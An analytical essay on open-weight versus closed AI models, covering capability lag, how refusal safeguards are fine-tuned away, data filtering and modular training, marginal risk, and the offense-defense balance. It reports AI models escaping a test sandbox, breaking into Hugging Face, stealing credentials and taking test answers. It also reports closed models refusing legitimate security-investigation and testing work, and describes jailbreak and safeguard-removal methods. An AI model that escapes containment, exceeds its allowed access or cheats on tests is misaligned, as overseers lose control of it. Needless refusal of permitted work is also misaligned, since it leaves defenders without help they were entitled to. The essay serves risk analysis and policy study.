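Faster research at closed companies would widen the gap in ability even if open models stayed the same number of months behind, because the gap is roughly the rate of progress multiplied by the lag. Epoch AI's figure of 8 points over four months, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, works out to 2 points a month. If that rate doubled and the lag stayed at four months, open models would trail by 16 points.

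Open developers can use AI in their research as well, including each other's models. K3.1 Pro scored 36.5 on PostTrain Bench, a test of whether a model can train other models, and Fable 5.1 scored 44.6. That difference is not enormous, but the closed companies also have more chips to run the experiments these models propose.

In 2027, open models will most likely remain three to nine months behind closed ones on public tests, with the lag varying from release to release, while the gap in what the models can do slowly widens. The lag seems more likely to widen than to collapse, since so many of the pressures favor widening. But public tests may become a poor guide, because a company that earns more from the research a model does than from selling access to it has a reason to keep that model private. Without access, rivals couldn't distil it, and testers like AISI and Raschka would see the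 public lag shrink while the real one grew.

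## Why safeguards come off released models, and attempts to make them last

Within months, open models match most of a closed model's abilities, including some of the dangerous ones. How much that matters depends partly on whether developers can build safeguards that still work once other people have the weights.

### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

Developers usually make a model safe by training it to refuse harmful requests, rewarding it for declining until it does so reliably. This changes how the model responds, but most of what it learned about viruses or explosives stays in the weights. Someone who undoes the refusal training can therefore get information that a model never trained on those subjects would lack.

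Anyone who can fine-tune a model can train it to answer requests it was trained to refuse, which takes far less work than teaching it chemistry. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI did this to gpt-oss before releasing it. Refusals of unsafe requests fell almost to zero, and the model's general abilities stayed about the same. Others did it after the release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, mention hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards.

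Researchers have tried to train refusals in more deeply, or to make a trained model forget a subject, with poor results. Casper and colleagues report that when independent teams attack such defences, even the best fail after several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each step being one round of adjustments to the weights. The defences can also fail without an attack. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested one of the strongest methods, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. It quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

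### Protections that need an operator

A company that keeps its model closed has other safeguards besides the model's refusals. It can check who its customers are, filter requests, monitor use, close accounts, and correct or withdraw the model.

Closed models need these extra protections because their refusals fail too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how the non-profit FAR.AI tested two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI. The testers discovered hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", which are prompts that get past a model's refusals on many subjects. xAI and Google can at least fix their models when they learn of such prompts.

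A company that runs the model itself can also limit access without cutting everyone off. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes large developers' safety policies as sets of if-then commitments. For example, if a model passes a certain level of dangerous ability, the company might offer it only to verified users. A developer can't do that with weights that anyone may download. The closest alternative is to sell access first and publish the weights later, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, which gives the developer some time to notice misuse while it can still decide not to publish.

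Companies that host open models can add filters and monitoring to their own services. Mistral has published Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A business can install it alongside an open model to make its chatbot safer, but someone who wants to use the model for a crime will leave it out.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Since nobody can reliably make a finished model forget, O'Brien and colleagues tried never teaching it the dangerous material. Their team, mainly from EleutherAI and AISI, chose biology and proceeded like this:

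1. They used a language model to pick out key terms from about 24,000 documents on biology that people could misuse.
2. A simple program searched the training text for those terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the total.
3. The team threw out the flagged documents. In one version, a small classifier checked those from the last stage of training and let the harmless ones back in.
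4. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered text, and trained another on unfiltered text for comparison.

Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training itself.

The researchers measured the effect with a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never showed the model the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

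The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the biology documents. The filtered models still substantially resisted this after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles had no effect on them.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many in absolute terms, because anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. Their attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and Casper and colleagues think such attacks may cost only tens of dollars. Getting the text is probably harder. The test and its accompanying documents cost their makers more than $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. The protection therefore depends a good deal on attackers lacking good data.

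Filtering doesn't protect against knowledge that the user supplies in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the right abstract. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the right paper may not need the model much. That is fair when a paper states the answer outright, but less convincing for a long project, where much of a model's help would be in explaining papers and spotting mistakes.

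Filtering training data also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Other teams filtered out toxic text, and some of the resulting models were easier to trick into misbehaving than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because answering a question about virology requires precise information that only a small share of documents contain, whereas being abusive requires no special knowledge.

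### Testing gpt-oss as an attacker would

OpenAI reduced the biology in gpt-oss's training data too, but it relied more on a test to decide whether to release the model. It made the most dangerous version it could and measured how dangerous it was.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

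In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1. In hacking, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model had not reached High.

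The comparison was a little unfair to gpt-oss, since Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival open models in the same way. That makes the finding of a small added risk more believable. But, as Wallace and colleagues warn, each release can look harmless next to the last one while the series moves steadily towards High.

METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR asked what the threshold for High was. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how far either model was from the thresholds. According to METR, o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations, so the assessment depended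 heavily on the fourth, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions.

The test gives no protection after release, and it covers only the attackers OpenAI had in mind. METR describes a case OpenAI did not account for, in which a biology start-up heavily retrains gpt-oss for legitimate purposes and then publishes the retrained model.

This kind of test is most reassuring when a model is clearly below the danger threshold. Zhang quotes Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that a clear "rule-out" of its next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. A closed company that is unsure can release a model with extra monitoring and tighten the rules later, but an open developer can't revise its decision after publishing.

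The reduction in biology data seems to have made little difference. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After both were trained in the same way not to refuse requests, they did about equally well on biology. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because half of a large collection of biology papers still contains a lot of biology, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their program flagged.

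### A model with removable parts

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people who need it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train a separate model for each kind of customer, but every extra model means another expensive training run.

In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei mentioned research by his company and the technology firm AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. He almost certainly meant GRAM, the method presented in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). GRAM develops an idea from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), which describes how to control which parts of a model learn from which training text.

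A GRAM model has a large shared core and several small modules. The main experiment used one module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Training on ordinary text adjusts the core. Training on a virology paper always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the core only half the time, so much of what is specific to virology ends up in the module. The developer can then switch off or delete any of the four modules, so one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

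Roland and colleagues score each version by how well it predicts text on a subject, compared with an ordinary model trained on everything:

compute ratio = (training the ordinary model needed to predict the text equally well) / (all of the ordinary model's training)

A ratio of 1 means the version is as good as the ordinary model, and 0.6 means it is as good as the ordinary model was 60% of the way through training. In a small trial on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the subjects it was meant to keep, and separately filtered models scored 0.96. On one subject it was meant to lose, the scores were 0.61 and 0.65, respectively. These scores are high for a missing subject, probably because a small model's progress on any text comes mostly from learning how language works in general.

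GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete, as they would be for text from the web. With only half the training data labelled, it scored 0.60 on the subjects it was meant not to know, compared with 0.85 for filtering (lower is better). A filter lets an unlabelled virology paper through, and the whole model learns from it. With GRAM, the virology module seems to absorb much of the knowledge in such papers, because it has already specialised in the subject.

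An open-weight developer could publish the model without its dangerous modules and sell vetted customers access to the full version on its own servers. That income might make the developer more willing to publish the rest. Roland and colleagues raise the possibility of such a release but didn't try one.

Their test of tampering was also mild. They fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens per subject, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect that an attacker with more resources could partly restore the missing abilities. They didn't test whether users could restore these abilities by supplying documents, though GRAM has no obvious defence against that. They also don't know whether the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into a useful assistant, would mix the separated knowledge back together.

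### What open developers report doing

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025, each from a different developer. Six mentioned choosing or filtering data for safety, some in only a few sentences. Only OpenAI reported testing its model after hostile fine-tuning. None mentioned training a model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or marking it so that people could trace copies. Developers may have done some of these things without reporting them. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss and presented no comparable tests.

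One reason for the silence may be that developers have few methods that work. Marks hidden in a model's weights or outputs often don't survive fine-tuning or compression. A developer could keep part of a model on its own servers and publish the rest, but nobody knows how easily an attacker could rebuild the missing part. Researchers haven't agreed on a standard way to test a model against tampering, so a developer's claim that its safeguards last is hard to check.

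Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 shows how little a developer can do about safety and still publish a leading model. The Next Web, relying on a TechCrunch report, says that Z.ai published no safety framework for the model. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking tests. Later, in November, Z.ai published a safety framework with the organisation Concordia AI.

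The missing refusals probably matter less than they seem to, because a determined attacker could have removed them anyway. They would mainly have stopped people acting on impulse or without technical help. The missing framework is more worrying, because without it outsiders can't tell whether Z.ai had measured what GLM-5.2 could do before a release it couldn't reverse.

### When a model can work out what it was never taught

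The experiments on removing knowledge used small models. Kimi K3 has about 560 times as many weights as the largest model that Roland and colleagues trained. The evidence is mixed on whether removal still works at that size or in a model with near-human capability.

Roland and colleagues trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights and found that filtering became more effective as the models grew. Larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the missing subject and were harder to retrain. This may be because a large model's advantage on a technical subject comes increasingly from specialist facts, which a filtered model can't learn from the remaining data.

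But Roland and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text, and a capable model can also reason. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which language models combined hints from many training documents to infer facts that no single document stated. They don't know how often this happens with dangerous subjects, or whether models that learn more from each document will need stricter filters.

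Biologists learn how a particular virus behaves by experimenting on it, and a model is unlikely to deduce the results from general principles, though it could look them up if someone has published them. Human experts search the literature of their field better than beginners do, so a model without a background in virology might search badly, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. Any such disadvantage should shrink as models improve. A skilled person can learn an unfamiliar subject from textbooks, and a model with near-human capability could presumably do much the same with documents its user provides.

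A developer can leave most of virology out of a model's training data and still have a model that nearly all its customers want, but it can't do the same with hacking, because finding a hole in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. Partial removal seems to achieve little. Moonshot took cybersecurity material out of K3.1 Pro's training data, yet the published model still got about nine-tenths of the unrestricted version's score on the company's own hacking test.

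The gpt-oss experiment gives a likely reason. Wallace and colleagues found that the model failed at hacking mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early on promising approaches. Developers are working hard to fix all of these because they also make a model worse at ordinary programming. As they succeed, their models should get better at hacking, even with no hacking material in the training data. A developer that publishes a very good programming model should therefore assume it is also publishing a fairly good hacking tool.

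## Attackers, defenders and the months between closed and open release

People broke into computers long before language models existed. The harm from releasing a model that can help attackers depends on what it lets them do that they couldn't before, and on whether defenders can prepare in time.

### What a release adds to existing dangers

A language model can describe the viruses that cause pandemics, and so can Wikipedia. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the debate about misuse had become so heated partly because each study covered a different part of the problem. They proposed six steps for working out the marginal risk of open models:

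1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish how much of this harm people already do without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given that existing harm and those defences.
5. Work out how easily people could defend against the addition, perhaps with the help of the same models.
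6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They then checked seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against the list. Four of them, on phishing, hacking, disinformation and biology, skipped step 4. The models may still have added to those dangers, but the studies hadn't shown it.

The evidence was already clear for fake sexual images of real people. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them with older software. Open image models also let people fine-tune a model on pictures of a particular woman and share the result with others who had no technical skill. Kapoor and colleagues describe several real incidents as "clear, demonstrated harm". The developer of a closed image model can block requests for such images, but nobody can block them on the many open models that run on a laptop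 or phone.

These image models were far below human ability at most work. They did harm because they were cheap to run and easy to modify, so a low *c* doesn't guarantee a harmless release. Better models can't fix the problem, since people still have the old ones. Kapoor and colleagues think the practical defence is to target the tailored versions and the sites that spread the pictures.

There is less evidence that criminals or spies have misused open language models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware called LameHug, which used an open-weight Alibaba model to write commands for collecting files from infected computers. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian hacking group. A programmer could have written those commands by hand, so the model probably added little.

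The record also covers misuse of closed models better than misuse of open ones. When hackers used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations in 2025, Anthropic noticed, closed their accounts and published a report. No company is watching when somebody runs GLM-5.2 on their own machines, so we would expect to hear less about the misuse of open models even if it were just as common.

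### Why a low finding doesn't cover the next model

In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had used an open model to search for software flaws automatically. They expected defenders to cope, because defenders can run the same search on their own systems and have better access to them. This depended on defenders keeping their better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on improvements in the models not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defence.

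That last assumption now looks doubtful. Llama 2, one of the leading open models when the assumption was made, could not have run a long attack by itself. Kimi K3 on average got about halfway through AISI's simulated attack on a company network. A finding of low risk for Llama 2 is very weak evidence about K3, just as one for K3 will be weak evidence about a model that finishes the attack every time.

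The baseline in step 2 also rises with every release, so small additions can build up, as Wallace and colleagues warned. If each of ten releases increases expected harm by 10%, together they multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) answer this by advising researchers to disregard the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. Marginal risk is still the right measure of what one developer changes by publishing one model. But a government that sets a rule for every developer should consider the ten releases together, because its rule affects all of them.

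### When wider access helps defenders

Even a large increase in what attackers can do might not matter if defenders gain more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. In both, as both sides invest more, attackers benefit at first and defenders later.

A toy version shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, and defenders fix everything they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws that they find and the defenders miss:

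usable flaws = 100 · *p* · (1 − *p*)

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Attackers gain if a better AI model raises *p* for both sides from 10% to 50%, but they lose nearly everything if it raises *p* from 50% to 99%. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* suggests that such effects may help explain what happens when AI scales up existing human abilities. So the July letter's signatories and Amodei could both be right about software, at different levels of AI ability.

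A lag between closed and open models can help defenders. If a program has 100 flaws, and defenders find 90% of them with the newest closed model while attackers find 50% with an older open one, attackers are left with 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 usable flaws. They would have 9 if both sides used the better model and 25 if both used the worse one.

Real software favours defenders less than the toy program does, for two reasons. First, if bugs are as rare as in Anderson's example, *p* stays close to zero even after a great deal of searching, so extra effort on both sides keeps helping attackers. Second, many organisations don't fix what they find. If a hospital never installs updates, an attacker can use every flaw that either side discovers, and better models only increase that number.

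Shevlane and Dafoe explain why computer security is an unusually favourable case for publishing flaws. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically over the internet. Attackers would also have had a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so publishing it helps them less.

Other fields lack some or all of these conditions. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Locks can't be updated by download as software can, and the only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system. Defending against viruses can be even harder. Scientists have looked for an HIV vaccine for decades without success, so knowledge about making a dangerous virus may help attackers without giving defenders anything they can use.

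Shevlane and Dafoe point out that when OpenAI held back GPT-2, its critics borrowed their arguments from computer security. But a model that can help with hacking, biology and fraud has no single balance between attack and defence, so releasing it could make software safer and also make pandemics more likely.

Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that published work most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, because the best attackers don't need it and the least able can't use it. More capable models probably extend that zone to less skilled attackers, because a model that can plan an attack and correct its own mistakes supplies much of the skill they lack.

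### The lag as preparation time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner thinks governments can't keep a fixed level of ability out of circulation for long. Training the best model costs more every year, but the cost of matching an older one falls fast. According to Toner, something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. To stop people from reaching that level, a government would have to watch more and more of them.

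She proposes using the delay instead. Once closed models show which abilities attackers will soon have, society has an "adaptation buffer", a limited time to build defences before those abilities become widely available. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes reducing the harm an ability does once it has spread, as a complement to controlling who develops it.

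Let *L* now stand for the lag between the first closed model with some dangerous ability and the first open-weight model with it. Let *D* be the time defenders need to prepare once somebody has warned them. If the warning comes as soon as the closed model has the ability, then

exposed period = max(0, *D* − *L*)

The exposed period is the time when anyone can download the ability but the defence isn't ready. The examples below use invented values of *D*. A six-month lag is close to the recent estimates for hacking.

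| Illustration | *D* | Exposed if *L* = 3 months | If *L* = 6 months | If *L* = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm installs a software patch | 3 weeks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A hospital group replaces its old systems | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months | 0 |
| A country builds a new defence from scratch | 48 months | 45 months | 42 months | 36 months |

Extending the lag from six months to twelve does not help the firm, which was never exposed. It protects the hospital group completely but shortens the country's exposure by only a seventh. Delaying an open release is therefore most useful when defenders need slightly longer than they have. When they need years, a few extra months hardly help, so they have to find a quicker defence or start before any model has the ability.

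Toner supports modest delays before open release, and she also wants better forecasts so that preparation can begin earlier. She thinks some of that preparation time has already begun. OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner took that as a sign that work on defences should begin at once.

The formula measures only time, but harm also depends on how many people attack and how much damage each attack does. Three years of exposure to an attack that almost nobody can carry out might do less harm than one month in which thousands of criminals empty bank accounts.

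### Where the formula breaks down

*D* starts only when defenders learn what is coming. If the warning arrives *w* months after the first closed model gains the ability, the exposed period becomes

max(0, *w* + *D* − *L*)

If a company uses a powerful model privately for five months without telling anyone what it can do, everyone else loses five months of preparation time. A good forecast makes *w* negative, which gives them more time to prepare.

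Defenders may also get no warning from a closed model. Toner worries that somebody could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then find out no sooner than attackers.

Theft can also eliminate the lag. A thief who copies a closed model's weights has the model at once, without the filters and monitoring on the company's servers. At first only the thief has it, which is better than a public release, but the weights may soon spread, as those of the first Llama did.

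Some attackers don't need an open model. An intelligence agency can train its own or hire excellent hackers, and a criminal may find a prompt that gets past a closed model's refusals. People facing these attackers are exposed from the first day, however long an open release takes, so that release adds less to their danger.

*D* also varies widely between defenders. Google can update its servers in days, while some organisations may still be running vulnerable copies of Log4j in the 2030s. An average *D* would hide the people most at risk.

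### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open-weight models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how they got in through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. An AI system that Hugging Face used to sort security alerts helped reveal the attack.

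The investigators then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the records to leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. So they ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. With its help they worked out what the intruders had done and which credentials they had touched in hours, when this would normally have taken days. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Fortune (2026) reported that their use of a Chinese model attracted even more attention than the attack itself.

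Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the intruders had been its own models. It had been testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, with their refusals reduced to measure their full ability. The models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of their test environment and onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, broke in and took the answers.

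This supports the July letter's argument about defenders, because Hugging Face needed a capable model and could get one only from an open developer. Closed models' safeguards hindered the investigators but not the intruders. GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it rarely refuses requests, which also makes it useful to criminals.

The release of GLM-5.2 probably helped less than it appears. Other open models were available, and one of them might have analysed the records well enough. Companies with closed models can also give defenders special access, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. With earlier access, the investigators might not have needed GLM-5.2, though they would still have had to send the stolen credentials to another company. Hugging Face says the case is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advises defenders to choose a capable model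 and have it ready on their own hardware before an attack.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, went further, saying the incident proved that AI safety would be solved in the open. His company depends on open models, and one investigation can't prove that. The case does show that keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee that it stays contained. Hugging Face faced an unreleased model before anyone outside OpenAI could prepare for it, so for this attack both *L* and the warning time were zero.

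Because the weights were closed, OpenAI was able to deactivate the prototype and restrict access to it afterwards. If someone had built the attack on a published model, other people could still be running that model today.

### When attack may be faster than defence

Much of the evidence on marginal risk in biology comes from experiments with volunteers. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information relevant to a biological attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to do the laboratory work.

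Hong and colleagues tested that practical part in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 novices laboratory tasks and randomly chose which of them could use AI models and which had only ordinary internet resources. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did a little better on four of the five individual tasks. From the combined results, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

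This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot from mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a competent virologist. But the range includes both a slight hindrance and a large improvement, and the trial provides little evidence about people who already have some training. Open models now exceed the closed models of mid-2025 in general ability, so people can download systems stronger than the ones Hong and colleagues tested. Somebody would have to repeat the trial to find out whether the low result still holds.

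Amodei worries about what happens if it doesn't. In Anthropic's July statement, his precedent for a slow defence is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for Covid-19 vaccines. The history mostly supports him. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators didn't authorise it until December, and many countries waited much longer for enough doses. AI can speed up the design, but that was already the fastest part, and trials, manufacturing and delivery took most of the time.

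If *D* is two years and the lag is six months, people are exposed for eighteen months. The lag is too short to prevent this, so the case for caution depends mainly on how likely a model is to give attackers serious help, and on whether anyone discovers this before publishing the model.

Some defences are quicker to put in place than a new vaccine. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks earlier and screening orders for materials that people could misuse. These work against many diseases, so governments don't have to wait for a warning about a particular virus or model. They also help against natural outbreaks, so they are worth paying for even if Amodei is wrong about AI.

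### An early warning about encryption

Over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2026, a rumour spread that an AI company had broken RSA, an encryption method that protects online banking and much else. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Elon Musk said he had heard it "from a few people". The four mathematical papers that Anthropic published on 30 November, based on the work of an internal Claude model, were much less dramatic than the rumour.

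RSA and the other common method, elliptic-curve encryption, rely on mathematical problems that would take ordinary computers impossibly long to solve. A large quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small particles to calculate, could solve them quickly, but nobody has built one large enough. NIST, the American standards agency, has therefore approved replacements, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA, that rely on problems about lattices (grids of points in many dimensions). One of Anthropic's papers describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack such problems. The other three support the security of lattice-based encryption, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

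The new attack matters in theory because of how its cost grows. If *n* is the size of each building block in the lattice and the number of blocks stays fixed, the cost grows roughly as

*n*^(*c* · log₂ *n*) = 2^(*c* · (log₂ *n*)²)

for some constant *c*. For very large *n* this is far smaller than 2ⁿ, the kind of growth that makes a problem hopeless. But the NIST standards keep *n* at 256, where (log₂ *n*)² is only 64, so the constant decides everything. If *c* were 16, the attack would take 2¹⁰²⁴ operations.

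The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the standards. Trying every possible 128-bit key, which is already out of reach, takes 2¹²⁸ guesses. The older attacks on these standards need much less computation than the new one, and they are impractical too. The panel expects researchers to improve the new attack but doesn't know whether they can ever make it useful. Martin adds that human mathematicians had yet to check the proofs, although a computer had verified them in a formal language.

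On 2 December three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that it wasn't clear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's result. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards. According to Hindustan Times, Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed on "a big deal" and told people to assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Yet Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

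Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the officials knew of something worse. That is a drawback of warning defenders while keeping the details from attackers, but the instruction was clear enough to act on. The cryptographers' panel also recommended continuing the move away from the old methods, because a quantum computer could break them with far fewer operations than the new attack needs.

Upgrading will take years. Many applications and devices carry their own encryption software, so organisations have to update them one by one, as MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains. The US government had already set deadlines of the end of 2030 for changing how its most important systems agree on secret keys and the end of 2031 for changing their digital signatures. Other systems have until 2035. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*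 (2026) tells agencies to reduce the risk from quantum computers as much as is feasible by the end of 2030.

Suppose a closed model had found a practical attack on RSA that worked on ordinary computers on 2 December, and an open model could find it six months later. If agencies kept to their deadlines, the most important federal systems would be exposed for about three and a half years, and the slowest for more than eight. Agencies would move faster in a real emergency, and some of the work is done. About 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, usually together with an older method. But a few months of lag would still allow time for only a small part of the work.

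Secrets create a further problem. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data so that they can read it when they find a way. If a message has to stay secret for *S* months, upgrading the system later doesn't protect a copy that somebody has already taken. For a message sent just before the upgrade, the exposed period is

max(0, *D* + *S* − *L*)

A medical record that must stay private for 30 years could be exposed for most of that time even if *D* were only a few weeks. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points to another risk, that thieves could steal a new code-breaking method from the AI company that discovered it. Attackers then wouldn't have to wait for an open model.

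Organisations can shorten *D* before anyone finds a practical attack. The panel recommends combining methods based on different kinds of mathematics, so that breaking one isn't enough, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a broken method quickly. Yaroslav Rosomakho, chief scientist at the security company Zscaler, told MeriTalk that leaders should measure how fast their organisation could respond if the recommended methods changed again. A bank that has practised this might replace a broken method in weeks, so even a short lag could be enough.

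## Who gains power if near-human models are open

Hugging Face's investigators could finish their work in July 2026 because they had an open model to use when closed ones refused to help. The refusals did them little harm. In an economy where AI does much of the work, a refusal could leave someone unable to earn a living, so it would matter a great deal who could refuse.

### Owners and dependants

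An accountant who does most of her work with a closed near-human model depends on its supplier, which can raise the price, restrict what the model will do, or close her account. In 2026 she could go back to doing the work herself, but once all her competitors use such models, she could not match their prices without one.

The supplier would also have considerable influence over speech if people did most of their reading and writing through its model, because it could decide which subjects the model discusses and how. Government may be the most worrying case. Rulers have always needed clerks, soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse orders. A ruler whose AI systems do those jobs needs fewer people's cooperation, and a company that controls the systems has power over the ruler.

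Open weights are the surest protection a user can have against this kind of control, because nobody can reprice, alter or withdraw a copy on her own machine. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander calls them the only way an AI can truly be its user's property. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic let people use a model for a time, under the company's rules. If AI becomes central to the economy, he writes, open weights could be the difference between being "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs" (yeomen were small farmers who owned their land). He doesn't campaign for open weights, though. He expects governments to ban them after the first serious attack, and he thinks there are other ways to stay independent, though they are fewer and harder.

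Microsoft's letter makes the related argument that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", where one company's breach or bad decision affects everyone who depends on it. Brookings adds that a few dominant suppliers might bend regulation in their favour and keep out new competitors. An article from Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, calls concentration of power a fundamental AI risk that only decentralised access can reduce.

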